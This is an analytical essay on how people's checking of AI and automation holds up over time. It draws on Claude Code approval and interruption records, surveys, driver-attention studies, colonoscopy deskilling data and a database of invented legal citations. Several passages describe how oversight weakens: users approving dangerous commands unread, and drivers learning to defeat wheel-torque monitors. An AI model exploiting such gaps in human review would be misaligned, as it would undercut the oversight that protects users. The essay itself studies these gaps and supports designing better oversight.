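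People's recollections suggest that reactions to errors vary a lot. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 49% of participants said that encountering invented answers had not changed their trust, 20% said it had reduced their trust slightly, and 31% said it had reduced it significantly. Some in this last group had not known about the problem until the survey showed them an example. Participants reported their attitudes only once, so the survey does not show whether lost trust returned or whether anyone checked answers more in the meantime.

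### Error rates in experiments and in ordinary use

Wrong answers were far more common in these experiments than in most ordinary use. The assistant was nearly always wrong in the film experiments and wrong half the time in the puzzle and fact-checking experiments, while the analyst's assistant is wrong 4% of the time. The high error rate is useful to experimenters because at 4%, most people answering six questions would never see an error. But it also makes the habit of accepting answers look more harmful than it usually is.

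In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants with a chatbot that was wrong half the time solved about 51% of the puzzles, slightly more than the 45.8% solved by people working alone. Based on these results, if people behaved the same way whatever the error rate, a chatbot would raise their accuracy as long as it was right more than 36% of the time. With one that was right 96% of the time, they would solve about 69%. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people decline as rarely when the AI's advice is usually correct. If they do, most of their answers will be right.

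A low error rate also changes what people should do when they doubt an answer. Participants in the first puzzle experiment rejected 7.3% of the right answers and 20.2% of the wrong ones. Suppose the analyst doubts her assistant's answers at the same rates. Out of 1,000 answers, she would doubt about 70 that are right and eight that are wrong. Only about 10% of the doubted answers are wrong, so she would be foolish to reject them all. But that is twice her break-even error rate, so she should look them up. About 3.5% of the other 922 are wrong, so she can reasonably leave those unchecked.

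Even a weak sense of doubt can support a useful policy of partial trust if a user treats it as a reason to check an answer rather than disbelieve it. Her doubt would be useless if she doubted right and wrong answers equally often, as the fact-checking participants seem to have done. She might also notice a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, as people often do when monitoring reliable automation.

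## Usage records and repeated surveys

Companies' usage records cover much longer periods than laboratory experiments and show what people did, but they rarely show how often the system was wrong. Repeated surveys can add what people thought of the system, as far as they can report it. In the evidence so far, reliance usually grows with experience, but people's stated opinions of AI often do not improve.

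### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, makes Claude Code, an AI agent for programming that can take actions such as editing files and running commands. By default, the user must approve each action. Users can switch to automatic approval and can interrupt the agent while it works.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

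These figures could mean that users drifted into checking less, that they changed how they supervised the agent, or that the more cautious users stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions.

Anthropic's preferred explanation for the rise in interruptions is a change in how users supervise the agent. Someone who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt, because she can refuse at the prompt, but someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. This probably explains only part of the rise. If each mode had a fixed interruption rate and sessions in both modes had equally many turns, the move to automatic approval could explain the whole rise only if users interrupted about 1% of turns when approving by hand and 21% when approval was automatic. A gap that wide seems unlikely, so experienced users probably also interrupt more within each mode. This may be because they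 set harder tasks, as Anthropic found that people interrupt more often when a task is complex.

Interruptions are also an incomplete measure of supervision, because an interruption shows that the user was paying attention at that moment, but not how much of the other 91% of turns she watched. The occasional checker in the game-theoretic models picks rounds to check at random, whereas a user interrupts when something looks wrong, so she will tend to miss errors that look right. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the study, plays down the increase, with a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The increase of four percentage points is small next to the 20-point rise in automatic approval, though it nearly doubles the interruption rate.

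Anthropic expects the interruption rate to level off as users settle into a stable style of oversight. The rate may already be leveling off among the most experienced users, but there are too few of them to be sure.

### Who reaches 750 sessions

The comparison between new and experienced users does not follow the same people over time. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged nearly five a day or more. Anthropic later reported that use of the tool averaged 20 hours a week, so these users need not be extreme outliers, but many people who tried the tool must have had far fewer than 750 sessions.

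Selection could account for the whole rise in automatic approval. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 new users always approve automatically, the other 800 never do, and nobody changes. If 60 of the 200 and 90 of the 800 reach 750 sessions, the share of automatic approval rises from 20% to 40%. This requires users who approve automatically to be about 2.7 times as likely as the others to reach 750 sessions. That difference is large but not absurd, because approving every action by hand makes heavy use tiresome. Comparing the early and late sessions of users who reached 750 would separate selection from changes in individual behavior.

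Default settings also make it harder to infer trust from usage records. Anthropic notes that some users may have taken a while to configure the tool the way they wanted. A new user who approves each action by hand may do so only because it is the default. If she finds the setting to turn off manual approval in her third week, her records will show a jump in reliance with no change in her trust.

### Whether the agent had earned it

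Even if individual users did hand more over to the agent, this would be drift only if the agent's reliability did not justify it. Anthropic has some evidence from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell 39%, from 5.4 to 3.3. Whether the staff cut back too far depends on the initial success rate. If it rose from 30% to 60%, failures fell by 43%, roughly matching the drop in interventions. A rise from 10% to 20% would mean only 11% fewer failures, in which case the staff reduced their interventions much faster than the agent improved.

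Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length also rose, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed around 45 seconds. Because the rise was smooth across model releases, Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and suggests that heavy users were also coming to trust the tool more. But users need time to find out that a new model is better, so their reliance could rise smoothly even if it depended only on the model's reliability. From mid-January, the longest turns got somewhat shorter as the number of users doubled, so new users can evidently change these figures without anyone's habits changing.

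Anthropic thinks people give the agent too little autonomy, if anything, because models can handle more than users let them do. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion. It also compares how long the agent runs with how long test tasks would take a skilled person, and acknowledges that these are different things.

Among businesses that build their own products on Anthropic's models, people had some part in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Under the break-even rule, people should usually be more involved in complex tasks, because errors there are likely to be more common and more harmful. But approving each step is impractical when there are hundreds, and people may review the finished work in ways that Anthropic's records do not capture. The agent also does some of the supervision itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code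 stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it.

### Approval without review

The figures on new users rest on the assumption that a person who approves each action is checking it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives reason to doubt this, because it reports that users approved 97% of the prompts they saw. However, the company had an interest in showing that people review prompts badly, since it was arguing for a feature that replaces most approval prompts with an automated check.

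A high approval rate is compatible with careful review. If one command in 1,000 deserved refusal, a user who read every prompt with perfect judgement would approve 99.9% of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed before starting work, which is more informative. People have more reasons to reject a plan, because plans are partly a matter of taste, but the contrast with commands suggests that users save their attention for decisions that settle a lot at once.

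In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

This looks like drift within a session. Suppose that reading a command takes ten seconds and repairing the damage from a dangerous one takes ten hours. The break-even rate is one dangerous command in 3,600, and 50 harmless prompts are far too few to show that the true rate is lower. The evidence for drift is limited, though, because the testers were not working on their own projects and so had little to lose from a disaster, and because those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest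 from the start. Even taken at face value, the decline accounts for a small part of the problem, because more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command early in a session.

If ordinary users review prompts about as well as the testers did, those who switch to automatic approval give up a check that would have caught about one dangerous command in seven. Effective checking would then have fallen by much less than the doubling of automatic approval in the usage records suggests. A user who lets the agent run and watches what it does might even supervise it better than one who clicks through every prompt.

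Users can also write rules that let the agent run certain commands without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules are too broad to be good examples of scope-limited trust. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any command and another 43% whose rules allow whole programming languages, which in practice permits nearly anything. Many people seem to have written rules broad enough to stop the permission prompts, perhaps without realising how much they were allowing.

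A quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals switched off altogether. This share is between the February figures for new and experienced users, but it isn't evidence of a trend, because the two measures may not match and the mix of users had changed. Later records will be even harder to interpret because Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans from 14 August 2026. This will reduce manual approvals even among users who trust the agent no more than before.

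### Managers who moved apart

Coding records average together people who may be changing in opposite directions. Researchers found signs of such a split when they followed 875 store managers deciding how much to delegate to an AI system. Managers who recognised the system's capability were very willing to delegate and worked with it more over time, while others tended to reduce its role.

The researchers used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which each person is always in one of a few states that nobody can observe directly. Here the state is a manager's willingness to delegate, which the researchers infer from her decisions. They also estimate how likely she is to move from one state to another. Suppose there are only two states, and a willing manager delegates 80% of decisions while a reluctant one delegates 20%. A willing manager is then four times as likely as a reluctant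 one to delegate a given decision, and 256 times as likely to delegate four in a row, if neither changes state in the meantime.

Groups of managers diverge when experience affects their chances of switching between reluctant and willing. Suppose a manager who is impressed by the system has a 10% chance each week of going from reluctant to willing and a 2% chance of going back, and that these chances are reversed for an unimpressed manager. If the two groups are the same size and half of each starts out willing, about 74% of the impressed managers and 26% of the unimpressed ones will be willing after ten weeks. In the long run these shares approach 83% and 17%, while the overall share stays at 50%.

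In the workplace study, managers' appraisals of the system affected their willingness to delegate, which in turn affected their later appraisals. This is the feedback loop between trust and use that Lee and See described, observed over a longer period than laboratory experiments usually cover. The study is therefore some of the better evidence that partial reliance can move towards extremes. But a hidden Markov model sorts people into a fixed number of states, so it would describe even a smooth spread of willingness as a few groups. Managers who are willing to delegate also may not delegate everything, and they can still check the results of the decisions they do delegate.

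The managers who were willing to delegate tended to perform better than the others. If delegation was the cause, pulling back was disuse rather than prudence. But good managers may also be quicker to recognise a useful tool, in which case they would have performed better anyway.

### More dependence and cooler attitudes

Repeated surveys of the same people can record attitudes that usage logs don't capture. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, followed up US adults who had taken part in a five-week experiment on social and emotional uses of AI. Of the 149 who had completed it, 114 answered the survey again a year later.

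| Average score | June 2024 | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on AI (5 to 20) | 6.01 | 6.33 | 6.87 |
| Motivation to use AI (1 to 4) | 2.13 | 2.36 | 2.17 |
| Positive attitudes to AI (1 to 5) | 3.84 | 3.90 | 3.65 |
| Negative attitudes to AI (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.17 |

Participants reported more dependence on AI than at the start, but they were hardly more motivated to use it. Suh and colleagues interpret the scores to mean that participants also felt less strongly about AI, whether positively or negatively. The rise in dependence was clear after 14 months but not after five weeks, which suggests that short studies can miss such slow changes.

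The change was small and uneven. Average dependence was still close to the bottom of the scale, and only 41% of participants scored higher at the end than at the beginning. The overall average rose by 0.86, so those participants' scores must have risen by at least two points on average.

The 35 people who dropped out were younger and more impulsive than those who stayed, and more of them had reported a mental-health condition. Including them could have changed the size of the rise in dependence, but hardly its direction. Their dependence scores would have had to fall by an average of 2.8 points to cancel the rise, but they had started only a point or two above the minimum, about the same as everyone else.

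The meaning of the rise is less certain. The survey measured people's own assessments of their dependence, including overuse and over-reliance, but not how often they checked an answer. AI systems also improved a great deal during the year, so some of the rise may be a sensible response to better tools. The experiment's active group had been told to use a chatbot every day for five weeks, but a year later Suh and colleagues detected no difference in dependence between that group and the other participants.

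### Confidence in checking

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) asked more directly about checking. They surveyed students and staff at a German technical university three times over about six months.

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 21 | 36 | 23 |
| Used AI daily | 52% | 64% | 96% |
| Average rating of AI's reliability (1 to 8) | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
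| Used AI for difficult problems | 52% | 53% | 74% |
| Confident of solving difficult problems alone | 90% | 86% | 73% |
| Confident of checking answers to difficult problems | 86% | 91% | 68% |
| Confident of checking answers to complex problems | 65% | 73% | 59% |

Hümmer and colleagues see a risk that people are handing harder problems to AI while losing confidence that they can check the results. For difficult and complex problems, though, that confidence rose before it fell. The samples were also small. On difficult problems, about 18 of 21 people were confident in the first wave and about 15 of 22 in the last. A 95% confidence interval for the last proportion alone runs from about 47% to 84%. The researchers treated the study as a pilot and did no significance tests.

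The group of respondents also changed between waves. At least 15 of the 36 people in the second wave were new, and the share of students rose from 43% to 61%. Departures alone can't explain the later fall, because only about three people in the second wave lacked confidence in checking difficult problems, compared with seven in the third. At least four people must have either changed their answer or joined after the second wave, but we can't tell which from the percentages.

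Lower confidence might also be better calibrated. Each wave included the same four mathematical problems, and just under half of participants solved the hardest one in the last wave, so some doubt was justified. Participants also saw the problems as harder over time. The share who called a question about right-angled triangles simple fell from 55% to 39%, while the share who would use ChatGPT for it rose from about 11% to 39%. These shifts reflect either changes in the participants or differences in who answered each wave.

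Some answers suggest that people built checks into their routines. The most common way of working in the last wave was to think first, search the internet, ask ChatGPT and then work on the result. The share who did this rose from 14% to 39%. Over the same period, the share who used AI to check whether something was correct rose from 52% to 70%. Checking with AI is a weaker safeguard, particularly if people ask the system that produced the answer.

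### What one survey can hide

Pyae surveyed 153 chatbot users once, so the results cannot show how trust or checking changes over time. Still, the correlation of 0.01 between trust and double-checking might suggest that people can come to trust a chatbot more without checking it less.

The result is sensitive to five respondents who gave the same answer to all ten rating questions. Careless answers like these can raise a correlation, because someone who marks "strongly agree" throughout appears both to trust and to check. Without those five, the correlation was −0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.04. If half the variation in each answer were noise, a true correlation of −0.24 would appear as −0.12. Pyae's data are therefore compatible with a modest tendency for people who trust more to check less.

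A correlation between people can differ from what happens within each person. Suppose an accountant rates her trust in an AI system at 4 out of 5, a student rates his at 3, and both check 80% of its answers. A year earlier, her trust was 3, his was 2, and both checked 90%. A survey in either year would show no link between trust and checking, even though each person checked less as their trust grew.

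Of the respondents, 68% said they always verify facts, 52% numbers and 37% creative ideas, while only 8.5% said they rarely verify anything. These answers describe a sensible policy, but Yazan and colleagues' browser logs are a reason not to take such descriptions literally. One of Pyae's respondents wrote that they usually trust the chatbot but always check its response, and many of Anthropic's users might sincerely have said the same about commands they approved with a click.

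Surveys and usage records can also miss people who stop using AI. Suppose 1,000 people each start by giving an agent half of their work. After a bad error, 300 abandon it and the other 700 give it 60%. Records of active users show reliance rising from 50% to 60%, although it has fallen to 42% across the original 1,000. Such records make it much easier to detect a move towards accepting everything than a move towards using nothing. A survey avoids this problem if it keeps contacting people after they stop using AI and they keep answering.

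### Where behaviour and stated trust part ways

In the survey by Hümmer and colleagues, people's ratings of AI's reliability barely changed between the second and third waves, while daily use rose from 64% to 96% and use on difficult problems from 53% to 74%. In the panel that Suh and colleagues followed, dependence on AI rose while attitudes toward it became less positive. Neither study measured trust itself, but in both, people seem to have relied more on AI without forming a higher opinion of it.

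Falling self-confidence is one possible reason, since in Gao and Lee's model it can lead an operator to hand over more work without trusting the automation more. The figures from Hümmer and colleagues fit this account: confidence in solving difficult problems alone fell from 86% to 73% between the same two waves. Their samples are too small and changeable to be strong evidence by themselves, but Park and colleagues observed a similar fall in self-confidence in 302 people within half an hour of essay writing.

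Other causes don't require a change in attitude. Employers may come to expect the speed that AI makes possible, colleagues may start using it, and a developer can change a default setting. Approval prompts can make reliance look lower than it is, because people can click "approve" without reading. An employer who monitored only trust ratings would have noticed almost no change between Hümmer and colleagues' last two survey waves. Approval records alone would have made most of Anthropic's testers look like careful reviewers until the dangerous command appeared.

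## Case records from driving, medicine and the courts

Car makers tell drivers who use partial automation to keep watching the road. Hospitals give doctors software that marks possible growths, but expect them to keep looking for growths themselves. Courts let lawyers draft with a chatbot but hold them responsible for every citation. In each setting, people have to partially trust a system while doing ordinary work, often for months or years. The records vary a lot in quality, from video of the same drivers over several weeks to lists of litigants caught filing false citations.

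### Attention in partly automated cars

Volvo's Pilot Assist steers a car within its lane and controls its speed, but the driver must be ready to take over at any moment. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied volunteers who drove with the system for a month. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, the volunteers at first seemed about equally attentive with and without automation. After a month with Pilot Assist, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. Adaptive cruise control, which manages only speed, had a smaller effect.

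*IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (The Truth About Cars, 2020) reports that, according to Ian Reagan, who led the research, drivers used to Pilot Assist were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with it on as when driving manually. This is probably a ratio of odds, since a later study with the same method estimated odds. The base rate is also low, because few people let go of the wheel when driving manually. If drivers did so 1% of the time in manual driving, 12 times the odds would mean about 11% of the time with Pilot Assist.

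The later study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, covered 29 people over four weeks. In two of its three groups, drivers using Pilot Assist were more likely to be distracted or take their hands off the wheel in the last two weeks than in the first two. The third group had high rates of both but no similar increase. Reagan said in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that the researchers could not be sure whether software changes explained the differences between groups. With only nine or ten drivers in each group, a few unusual people could also have caused the differences.

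The drivers who relaxed had learned something about the car, so their inattention is not necessarily drift. But drivers learn very little about rare faults in a month. Suppose a driver has to intervene once every 10,000 miles on average and drives 1,000 miles in the month. She has a 90% chance of seeing no fault that requires her to intervene. In a car ten times safer, she would have a 99% chance. A trouble-free month therefore raises the odds that she has the safer car by a factor of only 1.1, which hardly justifies being inattentive twice as often. These studies are small, but they recorded the same people's behaviour repeatedly and are among the best evidence that checking can decline with use.

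### Reminders that drivers learn to satisfy

Many cars monitor drivers' attention and issue a reminder when it seems to lapse. In a second project by IIHS and MIT, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Its Autopilot system monitored attention only through a sensor that detected turning force on the steering wheel. If the driver ignored a first reminder, the warnings escalated, and the car could eventually slow down and lock the driver out of Autopilot.

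Drivers learned to respond before the warnings escalated, and many used this skill to continue distracting activities, according to the trade publication Electronics360. IIHS president David Harkey compared this to training, saying drivers had learned that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", as quoted in the Colorado Department of Transportation's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*.

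Like the freelance researcher in the inspection game, the driver can adapt to the checks she faces. A sensor that measures force on the wheel gives her a reason to apply force, whether or not she is looking at the road. Fewer escalated warnings could therefore mean that drivers had become more attentive, or only that they had become quicker to apply force to the wheel. The approval prompts in Claude Code have a similar weakness, because a user can approve a command without reading it.

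Design seems to influence how willing drivers are to stay involved. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), drivers used to automation that switches off when they steer were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in tricky situations than drivers used to systems that allow some manual steering. People who choose different cars may have differed beforehand, but the result makes sense, since a system that switches off makes each small correction more of a nuisance.

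### Google's trial and the crash investigations

Google's self-driving car project gave up on shared driving after a trial in 2012. Employees used a prototype on the motorway part of their commutes. They had promised to pay attention throughout and knew that a camera was filming them, but one turned round at 65 miles per hour to look in the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone with. Google concluded that people trust such technology very quickly once they see it work. It also doubted that a driver who had stopped watching would understand the situation well enough to take over, so it decided to build cars that need no driver. A company's account of its own trial is weak evidence of how common such behaviour is, but the promise and the camera should have made these drivers more careful than most.

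Crash investigations cover only journeys on which something went wrong. When US road-safety regulators closed a long investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024, they reported many crashes in which an attentive driver could have seen the hazard in time to react. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found a driver two thirds responsible and Tesla one third responsible for a fatal crash in 2019. The driver had reached for a dropped phone while using Autopilot. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million.

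Such findings show that lapses in attention can kill, and that a court may hold the maker partly responsible for them. They can't show how often drivers stop watching, because nobody investigates the trips on which a driver looked away without incident or took over in time. They also don't show whether a driver who crashed had been more careful a year earlier.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

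Doctors judge the quality of colonoscopy partly by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor can dismiss a false alarm by looking at the marked spot, but she has to search the rest of the bowel herself to check for growths the software missed.

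Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied what happened to that search at four Polish centres. The centres introduced detection software at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. From then on a processor switched it on or off by date, so the same doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the introduction, excluding each centre's first 100 procedures after it.

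The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. In colonoscopies without AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the software was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age, sex and reason for referral hardly changed the result.

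Because the study was observational, something else may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 procedures in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that a busier schedule could lower detection. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas. The researchers could adjust for recorded differences, but the reason for referral was unknown for more than a third of patients.

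Other results from the study make deskilling less certain. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% rate without it in the first period. That would be expected if the patients or the workload had changed, although doctors who had come to search less carefully might do worse with AI too. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more serious, found per colonoscopy stayed almost the same at about 0.06.

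The fall was also concentrated in five female doctors, whose adenoma detection rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 male doctors went from 25.2% to 22.4%. If each group had kept its earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, and the five women account for about two thirds of that shortfall. They may have had more skill to lose, but their first three months may also have been unusually good, in which case their rate would tend to fall anyway.

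### Whether the effect lasts

Later evidence does not show the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had detection software, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. This study counted polyps of at least 5 mm, whereas the Polish study counted adenomas of any size. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed doctors at a single Japanese centre for three years, with the software installed in half of the examination rooms. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53.

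| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 13 | 53 |
| Colonoscopies without AI | 1,443 | 3,274 | 2,356 |
| When researchers measured unaided detection after AI arrived | On days without AI, while doctors used it on other days | After they had removed AI | In rooms without AI, while other rooms had it |
| Unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | 29.7% before, 30.0% after | Did not decline |

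Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors no longer have the software. The Japanese result fits this explanation less well, since those doctors worked with and without AI during the same period, as the Polish ones did. But three years is long enough for general improvement to hide a loss of skill. The Norwegian study can't exclude a modest loss either. Its six experienced doctors had a rate of 28.3% before AI, and the confidence interval for the change is consistent with a later rate anywhere from about 23% to about 31%.

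The evidence so far suggests that deskilling in colonoscopy is a real possibility, but does not establish it. In their reply to a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), published under the same title as the study, the Polish researchers took a similar view, saying they had designed the study to generate hypotheses.

### How disuse can remove the ability to check

Osmani doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose real skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. The difference matters for anyone who plans to resume checking when necessary, because a doctor who has become less thorough can decide to search properly again, but one who has lost the ability needs practice first. In their letter, van de Sande and colleagues describe a less worrying possibility, "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise one part of a task less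 and give more attention to others. They think this becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the software is absent or wrong.

Even if a user's beliefs about the system were always accurate, partial trust could be unstable because the user could lose the ability to find the system's errors. If the analyst's checks find every error, checking breaks even at an error rate of 5%, and this rate rises as she finds fewer. The assistant's error rate on court rulings is 12%, so checking them saves her time as long as she finds more than about 42% of the errors. Suppose she finds 90% now, but spends a year on other work while the assistant handles the rulings unchecked. If she could then find only 35%, checking would take more time than it saved, so she would have good reason not to start again, and her skill would keep falling without practice.

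The analyst may know exactly how often the assistant is wrong and still be right not to check, given her present skill. Her trap therefore differs from that of a user who never hears about errors. She could get out of it only by doing some checks as practice, even though they would not otherwise be worth the effort. Trattner's simulations of verification include the same danger, but nobody has yet measured how fast checking skills fade among people who use language models at work.

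### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists legal decisions about material that generative AI made up, most often citations of cases that do not exist. The total had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most of the cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

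The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023. A man was suing the airline Avianca over an injury, and his lawyers used ChatGPT to research their reply to a motion to dismiss the claim. They said they did so because a limited subscription made federal cases hard to look up. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including one called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with invented quotations. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel punished the lawyers more for defending the citations than for the original mistake. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to each judge whose name had appeared on an invented opinion.

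The lawyers' check on the citations failed because they went back to the source of the error, as did some participants in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. But the case is a poor example of drift. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who did the research, told the court that he had never used ChatGPT for legal research before. He seems to have relied on it fully from the start because he misunderstood what it was, so he had no habit of checking its citations that could have lapsed.

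### Why a count of failures gives neither a rate nor a trend

The database covers only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed. It leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed or that a lawyer removed before filing. It also doesn't show how many people used AI and checked its work properly. Totals depend on which cases are counted. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), had reached 100 British cases by October 2026, but it includes suspected ones.

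Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first part of the fourth. He attributes the decline mainly to better AI models. That is plausible, particularly since lawyers' use of AI has been growing. But the most recent figures will probably rise. The database grew by 879 cases between mid-May and late November. If the second quarter's cases were spread evenly, only about 700 cases date from that period, so the rest were probably older cases he found late.

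Even a complete count would not show whether people were checking more or less. Suppose people file a million documents prepared with AI in one quarter, and 2% of the drafts contain an invented citation. If filers catch 90% of these, 2,000 get through, and if a fifth of those reach the database, it gains 400 cases. In a later quarter, better models cut the share of faulty drafts to 1%, but filers catch only 80% of them. The database again gains 400 cases, although the share of faulty drafts that people miss has doubled from 10% to 20%.

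A database of invented cases also omits subtler mistakes, such as citing a real case that does not support the argument. Anyone can discover that a case does not exist by searching for it, but recognizing that a real case has been misused requires legal knowledge. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in AI research tools made for lawyers, even though those tools retrieve real documents before answering. If models now invent fewer cases but still misread real ones, the count of invented cases could fall much faster than the total number of errors.

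Scientific papers make a better record possible, because researchers can check every reference in a large collection, including those that caused no trouble. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 were invented. Since the 111 million also include earlier years, this estimate implies a rate for 2025 above 0.13%, or about one in 750. The audit found a sharp rise after language models came into wide use, which a tally of scandals could not have established. But it doesn't show whether individual scientists became less careful, which would require following the same authors from year to year. Invented references were especially common among small and early-career teams, so newcomers who never checked could have produced much of the rise.

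### What the settings share and where they differ

In all three settings, most checks find nothing. The car usually stays in its lane, the unmarked parts of the bowel are usually healthy, and most citations exist. The people checking remain formally responsible, but they get little evidence that their effort is useful, even when catching one error would justify hundreds of checks.

Responsibility encourages checking only if missed errors have consequences for the person responsible. Suppose looking up a citation costs a lawyer $25 of her time, and she pays a $5,000 fine if a court notices an invented one. Considering only the fine, checking saves her money when more than 0.5% of citations are invented if courts notice every invention, but only when more than 2.5% are if courts notice one in five. The damage to her client is the same in both cases. A doctor may never learn of an adenoma she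 missed, since it can take years to become a cancer and another doctor may find it. A driver's own mistake can kill her, yet drivers in the studies still let their attention slip.

Which form of partial trust works best also depends on the setting. A lawyer can look up every citation in a finished draft before filing it. If the stakes were lower, she could check only some of them, as the analyst does. A driver can't do either, because she can't go back to check the road she has passed, and watching a random tenth of it would miss most hazards. Scope-limited trust is more realistic for her, but only if the car can take full responsibility on certain roads and give her enough warning before they end.

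Looking up a case by name takes little skill, so a lawyer who has stopped doing it can start again right away. But recognising a flat growth in a moving image, or a developing hazard at 65 miles per hour, requires practice that the automation may take away.

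## What a lasting policy of partial trust needs

Partial trust tends to fail through ordinary habits. People check answers that look odd and miss errors that look right. They stop checking after a run of good results, ask a system to confirm its own answer, or keep their old habits after the system has changed. A policy can guard against each of these, but the evidence is much stronger for some remedies than for others.

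### Scope set by stakes and ease of checking

The analyst can use the break-even rate to decide which kinds of answer to check in full. Answers about court rulings need a full check because 12% of them are wrong. Answers that go into contracts need one because an error there takes ten hours to repair. But the rule works only if checks find the errors, and some errors are much harder to find than others.

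*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, cites a finding that AI summaries in clinical documentation contained invented material in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. A reader can look up a statement in a summary, but has to go back to the source to find an omission. Suppose the analyst wants summaries of rulings for use in contracts, 3.45% of them omit something important, and a five-minute check finds 40% of the omissions. She would lose about 21 minutes on average with an unchecked summary and about 17 with a checked one, including the check. If she can read the ruling herself in 15 minutes, she should do that and not trust the AI for such summaries.

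When an AI system takes actions as well as answering questions, the timing of checks also matters. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its outputs alone, and that some of those errors are irreversible. An irreversible action has to be checked before the agent takes it, because checking a sample of actions afterwards would be too late to prevent an error.

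### Checks fixed in advance

The analyst can check a random sample of the answers that do not need a full check, as long as she draws it before reading any of them, because her sense of which answers are safe is a poor guide. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), about 400 people answered difficult logic questions and could then change their answers after seeing a language model's advice, which was wrong half the time. Their confidence rose more when they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they made the right choice.

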